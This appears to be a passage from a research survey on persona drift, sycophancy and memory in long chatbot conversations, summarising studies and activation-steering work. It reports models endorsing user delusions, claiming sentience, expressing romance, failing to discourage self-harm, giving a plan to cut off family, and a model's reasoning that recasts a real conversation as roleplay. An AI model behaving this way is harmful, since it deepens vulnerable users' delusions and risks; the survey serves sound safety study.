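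A direct way to test the effect of distance is to repeat the instructions near the end of the context. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, did this in 1,200 conversations with four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and four automated judges rated the student's symptoms every four messages. Repeating the whole persona description reduced drift by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27%. Drift fell by 87% when another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the original ratings and wrote an instruction about what to correct.

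Repeating the description did not remove the drift completely, but this is only weak evidence that distance isn't the sole cause, because each repetition stayed in the context for only one reply. The tailored instructions were just as brief and worked far better, which suggests that an instruction's content matters more than how recently it appeared. But they had an advantage because they targeted the same symptoms that the judges were scoring.

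*ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in long programming sessions, though the amount varied widely across 23 models. Programming tools often compact a long session by replacing old messages with a summary. If the number of tokens or the distance from the opening instructions caused drift, compaction should reduce it, because it reduces both. Compaction did not reliably reduce drift, but inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens just before the next task brought back the usual assistant manner in all the models. The most likely explanation is that the summary preserved the content that caused the drift, while the new exchange gave the model something different to continue from.

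Drift can level off as a conversation gets longer. In *Drift No More?* (2025), models' replies moved away from their goals at first and then settled at a stable distance, which reminders reduced. If each turn corrected a fifth of the existing drift and added 2 points (invented numbers), drift would stop growing at 10 points, where the correction equals the addition. On this view, a change in how much drift each turn adds, for example because the user becomes more excited, matters more than another hundred turns of the same kind.

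*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises another explanation from the writer nostalgebraist, who argues that developers never fully define the assistant character. The model therefore has to fill the gaps with patterns from its training data, including descriptions of very different assistants. A user who asks the chatbot what it feels or whether it is trapped would soon reach parts of the character that developers left undefined. This would explain why conversations about therapy and philosophy lead to more drift than ordinary tasks, but it is harder to test than the effect of a reminder.

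### What accumulated text does to a model's answers

The most direct evidence about content comes from *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). "Belief" here means the position a model takes when asked. The team asked several models the same moral, safety or political questions before and after a long activity.

After ten rounds in which another model presented relevant facts, GPT-5 had changed its position on 72.7% of the moral and safety questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 27.2%. Most of the change in stated positions came in the first few rounds. The models also did tasks in which choosing a particular tool implied a position, and their choices kept changing as the rounds went on. A chatbot's stated positions may therefore shift early in a conversation, while its actions take longer to change.

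A model can change its position without anyone arguing with it. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of the political questions. The changes generally got bigger as conservative extracts grew from 5,000 tokens to 20,000 and 80,000. With progressive texts, models usually changed their positions early or not at all.

Geng and colleagues then removed the sentences most closely related to each question, up to 200 of them. In one set of cases, Grok had changed its position 90% of the time after conservative texts, and it still changed its position 83 to 90% of the time after the sentences were removed. The general outlook of the text seems to have mattered more than any particular argument in it. By analogy, pages of mystical talk could make a chatbot more likely to call itself conscious, even if no one had argued that AI is conscious.

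The effect of length is less clear, because longer extracts also contained more political argument and the team did not compare them with neutral texts of the same size. The removal test used only three conservative texts and ten questions. For the conversations, the team chose safety questions on which the paired models disagreed, which may have made changes more likely. Still, the experiments show that ordinary text can change a model's answers a lot without any attempt to break its safety rules.

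### Thirty days of worsening messages

The script by Sterna and colleagues, which has one message a day for 30 days, is closer to a harmful conversation. Four raters judged how far each of 15 models had moved from taking the user's ideas at face value to recognising a possible mental illness. Claude Haiku 4.5 first described the user's state in clinical terms on day 3, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did so by day 6. The two versions of GPT-5.1 did so on days 7 and 14, but neither advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.1 changed abruptly on day 21.

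Four of the models never reached that point: DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. Their replies gave less factual explanation and more emotional support as the user got worse. This might have felt to the user like growing sympathy for the delusion.

Eleven of the 15 models recognised signs of illness more readily as the conversation went on, but the messages also became more alarming. On day 1 the user is tired and asks whether companies track his data. By day 10 he asks whether someone is targeting him in particular, and by day 13 he suspects that his family is repeating planted messages. The length of the conversation could have made the models worse at recognising illness, while the clearer symptoms more than offset this effect.

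To separate the effect of the conversation's length from that of the messages' content, the team would have needed to send a message from late in the conversation at the start of a new one, and again after several weeks of harmless messages. Comparing the models with one another is still fair because they all received the same messages.

### Real conversations with earlier messages restored

DelusionEval avoids this problem, because a model can get the same troubling message with more or less of the real conversation before it. Moore and colleagues replayed the 589 histories to 16 models and looked for 16 chatbot behaviours. The table shows how often seven of the models produced four of these behaviours, each measured on histories chosen because they contained it.

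| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (low reasoning) | 19.4% | 26.7% | 28.1% | 14.0% |
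| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

Given identical text, the models endorsed delusions at rates from about 1% to 62%, so a long, troubled history does not force a model to go along with it. Newer and larger models were not always safer. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on three of the four behaviours. When a user recalled promising to make the chatbot feel things, the larger GPT-5.4 replied, "That changes everything," while GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense.

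Moore and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length only on GPT-5.4, by adding up to 400 earlier messages. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 messages added. With longer histories, GPT-5.4 also showed more delusional behaviour and discouraged violence less often.

The figure for self-harm is based on few people. The team had 40 suitable histories from six users, and only those with at least 350 earlier messages could count towards the higher figure. Users with such long conversations may also write messages that are harder to answer well. For delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, the team also charted results using the same set of histories throughout, which removes this problem, but published no such chart for self-harm.

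### Length or the chatbot's own earlier behaviour?

The regression that Moore and colleagues used to separate length from the chatbot's earlier misbehaviour has this form, fitted within each category of behaviour:

y = α + β_d × (N / 100) + β_p × (p / 0.1) + error

Here y is 1 if the new reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the behaviour. The coefficient β_d is the change in the rate for every 100 added messages when p stays the same, and β_p is the change when p rises by ten percentage points and N stays the same.

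For every 100 added messages, relational behaviour rose by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, while discouragement of harm fell by about 4. The effects on sycophancy and on encouraging harm were too small to distinguish from zero. If two histories had the same share of romantic replies but one was 200 messages longer, the regression would predict about 12 points more relational behaviour after the longer one.

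Moore and colleagues conclude that length has an effect beyond that of the chatbot's accumulated behaviour. This slightly overstates the result, because the regression holds constant the share of earlier replies that show a behaviour, not their number. If 30% of the replies are romantic, a history of ten replies contains 3 romantic ones and a history of 110 contains 33. The 33 may well have more influence than the 3, but earlier romance has the same value in both cases, so any difference counts as an effect of length. The regression also doesn't account for other earlier behaviours, such as claims of sentience before a romantic reply.

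The sycophancy result needs similar care. DelusionEval also counts deserved praise, so a constant rate could hide a shift towards undeserved praise. The judge also read the preceding messages, and a longer history may have affected its scores. The experiment does show that adding more of a real, harmful conversation can make a fairly safe model less safe, but it can't show whether the same number of harmless messages would have had that effect.

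The written reasoning of one model, Qwen3.5-397B, suggests how the content of a conversation may contribute to harmful replies. This reasoning often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as creative writing or roleplay. In one case, the model wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. It then answered in character, although the user had given no sign of thinking it was a story.

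### When a longer history makes a model safer

A longer delusional conversation does not make every model behave worse. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested each of five models with none of a delusional conversation, its first 50 turns, and all 116 turns. A researcher had created the conversation by chatting with GPT-5 Instant as Lee, a depressed and isolated man. By turn 50, Lee and the chatbot were exploring the idea that reality is a simulation. By turn 116, the chatbot called itself Anima and claimed to be becoming conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

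The team then sent each model the same test messages, which asked, for example, about stopping psychiatric medication or cutting off family. Human raters, who did not know which model had written a reply, scored four risky and four protective behaviours from 0 to 3. The table gives each model's average scores over the three history lengths, and how its scores changed as the history grew.

| Model | Risk | Safety | Change with a longer history |
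|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Risk fell slightly and safety rose |

GPT-4o changed the most. Its risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. When asked about its inner life in a first message, it denied having emotions or consciousness, but after the full history it replied, "I am an emergent mind". Grok's risk score was already 1.65 with no history. In reply to a first message from a user who wanted to cut off his family, it gave him a plan for doing so.

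The safer models often used the same history to help the user. They acknowledged that earlier replies had been mistaken and drew on the established relationship to steer him towards other people. A long conversation therefore does not by itself make a chatbot worse. Short tests can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in a long conversation. They would have overstated GPT-4o's safety and missed some of the protection that Claude and GPT-5.2 offered.

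These scores come from one conversation and 12 test messages, usually with one reply per model at each length. The raters also knew how much history each model had received. Lee's ideas became more extreme between turn 50 and turn 116, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content. It still shows that the same added context can push two models in opposite directions.

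One explanation is that a delusional conversation history contains evidence that the user is unwell, which should make the model more careful, but also dozens of replies, apparently the model's own, that accept the delusion and that the model may imitate. As the history grows, the model's behaviour will improve if it relies more on the evidence than on the earlier replies, and worsen otherwise.

That may also help explain why GPT-5.2 became safer in this experiment while GPT-5.4 became less safe in DelusionEval. Lee's first message, without any history, gives a model little to judge him by, so 50 turns add much more evidence. Most replies in DelusionEval already follow several messages of troubled conversation, so hundreds more may add little evidence but many more bad examples. The two experiments also differ in their models, conversations and scoring, and any of these could be the real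 reason. Neither team replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with sober ones while keeping every user message. Doing so would show how much of the harm comes from those earlier replies.

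## Does memory of the user make the behaviour worse?

Starting a new chat removes a long delusional conversation from the context, but memory can bring part of it back. Memory made little difference to how people felt about the chatbot in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, but there is stronger evidence that it makes chatbots more likely to endorse false claims.

### How memory reaches the model

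Memory reaches the model as text added to the context, in one of three forms:

- Full history. The product puts earlier conversations into the context word for word, so the model reads both sides, including any corrections. Long histories are expensive to process and may not fit.
- Retrieved passages. The product keeps notes or extracts from earlier chats and, for each new message, looks up the ones closest to it in meaning.
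- A short profile. The product places a list or paragraph of facts about the user in the system prompt, whatever the new conversation is about.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe a fixed set of memories in the system prompt as the usual design in commercial assistants, judging from system prompts that people have managed to extract. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, set out the steps for a system that retrieves its notes:

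M = extract(past conversations)

R = retrieve(new message, M)

reply = model(new message, R)

In the extraction step, a language model reads past conversations and writes short notes, such as "the user is vegetarian". The retrieval step often turns the new message and each note into lists of numbers and picks the notes whose numbers are most similar to the message's. The model then reads those notes along with the message. If the notes form a short profile, the system skips retrieval and gives the model all of them every time.

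A note about the user can change a model's answer even when the user isn't pressing for agreement. Xiang and colleagues asked models neutral factual questions, such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space, with and without a note that the user had learned the wrong answer at school or in some other ordinary way. Of the three models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the largest changes. With the note, its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3% and its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

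### Profiles made from real conversations

Most studies of chatbot memory use invented users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) instead had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, for anything they would normally ask one. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept each student's exchanges in a single conversation. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, and the average conversation was 34,416 tokens long.

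The team then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that all ten posters had behaved badly. The team rewrote the posts so that any student could have sent them, then gave them to five models with no context, with a student's real history, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample.

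| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with real history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |

The changes are regression coefficients. Strictly, they describe students who were neither men nor liberals, because the regression has separate terms for those two groups. But none of these terms was statistically significant.

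In three of the models, a short profile of the user worsened the behaviour far more than the long conversation it came from, so length can't explain the difference. Only the profile came with a prompt asking the model to personalise its reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user.

Some of the effect of the real histories also had nothing to do with the user. The team made synthetic contexts of the same length by joining unrelated conversations, written by ChatGPT, about facts and writing tasks. These raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. For the last two models, this was close to the effect of real histories. Llama's figures are the least reliable because it wrote gibberish after many of the long contexts, so the team excluded 55% of the synthetic contexts and 38%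 of the real ones.

Information about the user mattered more in a second test, in which the students rated how closely explanations of ten political issues matched their own views. Giving the model a student's history made no clear difference on average. The explanations moved towards the student's views only when the model could guess those views from the history. For each one-point increase in the accuracy of the guess, on a five-point scale, the match improved by 0.20 points out of 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 with GPT-4.1 Mini. A profile that states a preference outright can have a much stronger effect. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reversed the stated preference in profiles that had produced this kind of mirroring, and 94.8% of the replies switched to the opposite side.

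### Why a few notes can do more harm than the whole conversation

Extraction can separate a user's mistaken belief from the chatbot's reply to it. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (*Recalling Too Well*, 2026) tested whether this matters. They had language models write short conversations in which a user voices a misconception or a dubious moral rule, then asked a model questions it would get wrong if it adopted the user's belief. They measured the share of questions on which the model had been right without context but now chose the user's wrong answer.

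With the full conversation in the context, GPT-5.2 switched to the wrong answer on 5.7% of the moral questions. With notes from Mem0, a commercial memory service, it switched on 41.2%, although the notes were only about 47 tokens per conversation. With two other services, MemOS and Zep, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. On science and medicine questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Models may have treated a stored moral rule as the standard the user wanted them to apply, which makes less sense for a question about chemistry.

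The researchers also varied how the chatbot in the original conversation had responded to the user. When the chatbot pushed back instead of supporting the moral rule, the rate of wrong answers with the full history fell from 15.5% to 5.3%. With Mem0's notes, the rate only fell from 43.7% to 42.1%, because Mem0 recorded the user's belief but not the chatbot's objection. But if the user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. If a user argues with a chatbot for weeks and never backs down, the chatbot's memory could therefore end up containing the user's theory but none of the objections to it.

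Part of the harm came from how the prompt presented the notes. When Bensal and colleagues put the whole conversation into the prompt normally used for memories, the rate on moral questions was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% under a minimal prompt. With extracted notes, the rate was 31.2% under the memory prompt and 27.7% under the minimal one. Both the extraction and the prompt's wording therefore seem to matter, so the instruction to personalise probably accounts for only some of the large effects that Jain and colleagues found.

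A different form of memory can reduce this effect. When the team replaced Mem0's notes with a prose summary that kept both speakers' contributions, at roughly 15 to 25% of the conversation's length, the rate of wrong answers on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. The model also did slightly better on a separate test of remembering facts. When the user was right, Mem0's notes helped the model correct 86.7% of its wrong answers to moral questions, though there were only about ten to correct. The notes seem to move the model towards the user's view, whether or not that view is sound.

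### Thirteen contexts for the same message

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the most complete experiment on personalisation, using their SycoDrift probes. They wrote each probe for one of 953 invented people from a public collection, which supplied a one-paragraph profile and a long conversation for each person. They put the profile in the system prompt.

Three of the 13 contexts had no earlier conversation. One was empty, one contained the right person's profile, and one contained the profile of someone as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. The other ten used five kinds of conversation, each about 32,000 tokens long, with and without the right person's profile. The table gives the changes in the rate of inappropriate agreement, in percentage points.

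| Conversation before the probe | Change without the profile | Further change when the profile is added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (baseline) | +7.0 |
| Maths, science and coding only | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| The user's own | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| A different person's | +2.2 | +2.8 |
| About half the user's own, the rest technical | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| About a tenth the user's own, the rest technical | +2.4 | +2.0 |

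With no context, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average, so the profile alone raised the rate by roughly a third. The wrong person's profile raised it by only 0.35 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Personal details at the top of the context therefore have to fit the person making the claim to cause the effect, as they nearly always do in a real product. The fit may matter because a claim sounds more reasonable coming from someone whose background matches it.

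Conversations had a different effect from profiles. A stranger's conversation raised inappropriate agreement slightly more than the user's own did, so this effect can't depend on knowing the user. Personal talk of any kind may set a more accommodating tone than technical talk, and the model may also have imitated the chatbot's earlier replies in the conversations.

### Working out the interaction

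The technical conversation and the profile form a two-by-two experiment. All the figures are percentage points relative to the baseline.

| | Without profile | With profile | Effect of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 0 | +6.97 | 6.97 |
| Technical conversation | −1.45 | +2.42 | 3.87 |

It would be a mistake to read the 2.42 as the effect of the profile after a long conversation. The technical text had already lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so the profile's effect there is 2.42 − (−1.45) = 3.87. If the effects of the profile and the text simply added up, the two together would give 6.97 − 1.45 = 5.52. The measured figure is 3.10 points lower, and that shortfall is the interaction:

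(2.42 − (−1.45)) − (6.97 − 0) = 3.87 − 6.97 = −3.10

The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.6 to −2.6, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The technical conversation removed about 44% of the profile's effect, and the user's own conversation about 74%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer two explanations. The profile may have less influence because 32,000 tokens separate it from the probe, much as opening instructions may lose influence in a long conversation. It may also add little, since the user's own conversation already reveals much of what the profile contains.

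Redundancy can't explain the result with technical text, which contains nothing about the user. Distance can't fully explain the results either. The profile was about equally far from the probe in all the long conversations, yet it added 3.9 points after technical text and only 1.8 after the user's own conversation. Both explanations may be partly right, but they don't easily explain the other rows of the table. A stranger's conversation also weakened the profile's effect, to 2.8 points, without repeating any of the profile's information. And a conversation with only a tenth of its text from the user weakened it almost as much as one that came entirely from the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the weakening is real but that its cause is unknown. Moving the profile to just after the technical text would test distance directly, because the total length would stay the same, but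 none of the 13 contexts does this.

Whatever the cause, the profile had its largest effect when the user's message came straight after it, as it does at the start of a new chat. A user who starts a new chat to get a fresh opinion may therefore be asking when memory has the most influence.

### Differences between models and subjects

The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, so the average of seven points is a poor estimate for any particular product. The yes-or-no measure also misses smaller changes, such as a model moving from a mild challenge to a neutral reply. On the seven-step scale of agreement, replies moved an average of 0.47 steps towards the user, and every model moved in that direction.

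The effect may also depend on the subject. With the profile, inappropriate agreement rose by 11.6 points on claims about the nature of AI, from a starting rate of 18.9%. It rose by about 5 points on factual claims and 6 on users' beliefs about themselves. The team did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. If the pattern holds, memory would increase agreement most on whether the chatbot is conscious, a subject that comes up in many of the harmful logs.

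A profile might also reveal that a person wants approval. Two language models rated how strongly each profile suggested this, and the profile's effect on agreement was only slightly larger for people whose profiles were rated higher. Signs that a person wants approval were therefore probably not the main reason profiles affected agreement.

All the models ran with their extended reasoning switched off, so the results may not carry over to products that reason before they reply.

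### When personalisation changes the tone but not the judgement

A chatbot that knows its user can be kinder without being less honest. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) measured warmth and independence separately in nine models. They generated 500 personas with random traits such as age, education and personality, then gave each model the same question with and without a randomly chosen persona. An automated judge compared the two replies, so a result of 50% means the persona made no difference.

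When users asked for personal advice, the judge found the personalised reply more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs and more hedged in 70.0%, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%. The models used the persona's traits to suggest another way of seeing the situation. When users asked whether they were to blame in a dispute, the personalised replies were again warmer, but the judge found no difference in how much blame they assigned.

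The outcome was different in debates, where a model first argued for a position and the user then said, "I strongly disagree with your argument." The personalised reply was more open to the user's side in 72.6% of pairs. In a check with one model, Qwen3 235B, neutral text in place of the persona did not make the model more open, but basic demographic details alone did.

Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the chatbot's role, since an adviser is supposed to offer a second opinion and a peer is supposed to get along. The tasks also differed in the information they gave the model. In the debates, the user had just stated an opinion that the model could move towards. The advice questions had lost most of their backstory in preparation, so the persona may have given the model a basis for interpreting them differently. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

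The result on blame conflicts with that of Jain and colleagues, who used posts from the same Reddit forum and found that profiles made three models much less likely to find fault with the user. Their profiles came from real conversations and included an instruction to personalise. Kelley and Riedl gave no instruction about how to use the persona, and they compared pairs of replies instead of counting how many found no fault. The instruction seems the most likely reason for the disagreement, but no one has tested this by adding the same instruction to both kinds of profile.

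Personal details had a stronger effect when the user used them in arguments. Over ten rounds of debate with a simulated user, Qwen3 235B gave up its position more often when the opponent filled every rebuttal with invented personal experience, but not when the model was only given a description of the opponent. This effect comes more from the user's messages than from memory.

### Memories that contain the user's beliefs

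Models' independent judgement suffers more when the stored information relates to the claim itself. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, with and without memory systems, on 1,700 questions based on the interests and histories of 20 people. Some questions contained a factual error related to the user's interests, and others invited the model to take the user's side in a moral or social dispute. The table shows scores for resisting sycophancy, where 100 is complete resistance.

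| Model and test | Without memory | With memory (range over four systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, factual errors | 81.0 | 37.8–44.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, disputes | 83.4 | 43.4–51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual errors | 88.6 | 55.8–62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, disputes | 87.8 | 56.2–67.0 |

A third test asked about events that had never happened to the user. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.5 without memory and between 22 and 27 with it, although a stored record ought to help a model notice that the events were made up. A plausible story may be harder to reject when the context is full of similar real ones.

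*OP-Bench* reports that adding memory lowers the overall score by 26.2 to 61.1%, but this drop is a poor measure of sycophancy because fewer than a quarter of the questions test for it. Others check whether the model brings up irrelevant personal details, and a model without memory passes these almost automatically because it has none to bring up.

Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems returned notes even for unrelated questions, and that models gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. As with fading instructions, this attention is correlated with the behaviour, but the correlation does not prove that it causes the behaviour.

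Kelley and Riedl's personas described who the user was but not what the user thought about the question. The memories in *OP-Bench* were much more closely related to the claims in its questions. A chatbot may mostly change its tone when it knows who the user is, and change its answer when it knows what the user believes about the question. The debates fit this idea, since the user's opinion was in the message itself.

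If memory of the user does make the behaviour worse, removing irrelevant memories won't solve the problem, because a memory of the user's mistaken belief about a question is relevant to that question. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this kind of filter in *PersistBench*. When they had another language model choose which memories to pass on, sycophancy hardly changed. A strict similarity threshold cut the rate of sycophantic failures from 88% to 14%, but largely by withholding memories altogether, and the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

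Those failure rates, and the median of 97% across the benchmark's 18 models, are high by design. The team searched for the combinations of memories and questions most likely to cause sycophancy, and counted a combination as a failure if even one of three replies was sycophantic. GPT-5.2 still did much better than the rest, with a failure rate of 59%.

### Invented users and hidden memory systems

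Invented profiles are short, consistent and up to date, while a real product's memory may hold a few scattered facts, some of them wrong. For this reason, Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens to ordinary users. Jain and colleagues used real histories, but from only 38 students, who mostly wanted help with everyday tasks. None of these experiments used a memory profile taken from a real delusional conversation.

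The experiments also use a fixed memory and score what follows. In a product, the memory shapes a reply, the user responds, and the system writes new notes about the exchange. Over weeks, an exaggerated note could become more exaggerated, or a correction the user accepted could replace it.

Researchers can't examine the commercial systems directly because companies don't offer their chatbots' memory features through the programming interfaces that researchers use, so Jain and colleagues had to build their own profiles. OpenAI's *Dreaming* partly explains how ChatGPT's memory works. The memory began as a list of facts saved mostly on request, and now a background process reads many past conversations and keeps a combined record up to date. Users can read and correct a summary of this record, but according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI acknowledges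 that the summary may not show everything ChatGPT remembers. A researcher with a user's full chat logs and the summary could therefore still be missing part of what the model read.

OpenAI says good memory should carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current. A memory that preserved a user's belief that he had broken the internet's encryption could do all three. Because users can turn memory off, researchers could send the same messages from one account with memory on and then off. This would measure the effect of the whole memory system, but it wouldn't show which stored sentence was responsible.

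## What changes inside the model when its persona drifts?

Conversation history and stored memory both become part of the text a model reads, and the model calculates its reply from that text. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers used in these calculations, so researchers can follow the calculations while a conversation goes wrong. They can also alter the calculations and see whether the replies improve.

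### Activations, directions and projections

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that represent each token inside the model. The model calculates a new list of these numbers for each token at each of its layers, usually several dozen. Just as two numbers can mark a point on a map, a list of 5,000 numbers marks a point in a space with 5,000 dimensions. Many properties of text correspond roughly to directions in this space. For example, the points may shift one way as replies become more formal and back as they become more casual.

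The projection measures how far an activation h lies along a direction v. If v has length 1, the projection is

⟨h, v⟩ = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

A projection measures one property of the model's state and ignores the rest. For example, in an invented model with only two dimensions, the activations (1, 3) and (5, 0) are quite different points, but they have the same projection onto the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), because 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 and 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 both equal 3.

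In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait. They calculate it like the steering vector for warmth, by subtracting the average activation for replies that don't show the trait from the average for replies that do. Researchers can use the vector to steer the model, or to monitor the trait during a conversation by tracking the projection of the model's activations onto it. Kirk and colleagues used a vector of this general kind to steer the chatbot in their trial with people.

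### The direction of the default assistant

*The Assistant Axis* extends the method from single traits to whole characters. The team drew up 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and oracle, and had three open models play them: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. An automated judge picked out the replies that expressed the role, and the team averaged their activations at a middle layer to get one vector per role. The team also recorded each model answering the same questions in its usual manner. The Assistant Axis is then

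axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of the role vectors

A high projection onto the axis means the model is close to its usual persona, and a low projection means it resembles a typical role.

The team also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points differs most. In all three models, the first of these directions had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. The default assistant was almost at the evaluators' end. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). In ordinary chats, differences of character explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and much of the rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar.

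Steering along the axis changed how the models described themselves. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally said it was a language model called Qwen. After the team steered it away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When the team steered much harder, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose whatever their role. The harmful logs contain a lot of similar language, but this result came from strong artificial steering, so it doesn't show that an ordinary conversation can push a model that far.

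The team's choice of roles affects which direction comes out first. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) used social roles ranging from micro to macro scale, and the main direction followed that scale. The default assistant sat in the middle range instead of at one end. "Distance from the assistant" is therefore the main difference among these 275 roles, but not necessarily among all characters a model can play.

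### Which conversations cause drift

To measure persona drift, the team had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with each of the three open models. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems people take to a therapist, and the nature of AI. One simulated user was a perfectionist graduate student who wrote late at night, when their therapist wasn't available. Another was a media artist who speculated about how AI would evolve.

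In all three models, and with all three simulated users, the projection fell much further in conversations about emotional problems and the nature of AI than in conversations about coding. The models mostly stayed in their usual range in writing conversations too, though Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. Llama drifted most in conversations about AI.

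A low projection tended to follow messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience was like, asked it to write in a specific voice, or disclosed something painful about themselves. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit tended to keep the model in its usual persona.

The instructions to the simulated users may have exaggerated the drift. They described the purpose of the role-play as "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model, which most real users aren't trying to do. The instruction was the same for every topic, so the comparison between topics is more reliable than the amount of drift. Even that comparison may be a little skewed, because it's easier to provoke a chatbot in a discussion of consciousness than in one about a broken script.

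### Sudden shifts or gradual build-up?

The team then tested how well the user's latest message predicted the position of the model's next reply on the axis, and how much that position had changed since the previous reply. They turned about 15,000 messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and ran a regression for each of the two measures. R-squared, the share of the variation that a regression explains, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the change.

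An invented conversation shows why this matters. A user sends two practical messages and then three similar messages about a painful subject.

| | Practical | Practical | Painful | Painful | Painful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position if only the latest message matters | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Position if each painful message adds a push | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

If only the latest message matters, every painful message puts the model at position 4. The change is −6 the first time and 0 after that, so the message predicts the position but not the change. If each painful message adds a push, the change is −2 every time while the position varies, so the message predicts the change better than the position. The measured figures look more like the first case, which is evidence against a simple build-up in which every emotional message moves the model a little further from its default.

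The figures don't rule out other kinds of build-up. The team acknowledges that each message depends on the conversation before it. In one of its conversations, the user insisted that Qwen was "not just pattern matching", which makes sense only as an answer to something Qwen had said. If the painful messages in the table became more desperate each time, their wording would indicate how far the conversation had gone, and a regression could predict the model's position from the latest message even though the whole history had produced it. Sending the same late message at the start of a new chat and comparing the model's two positions would separate the effect of the latest message from that of the history.

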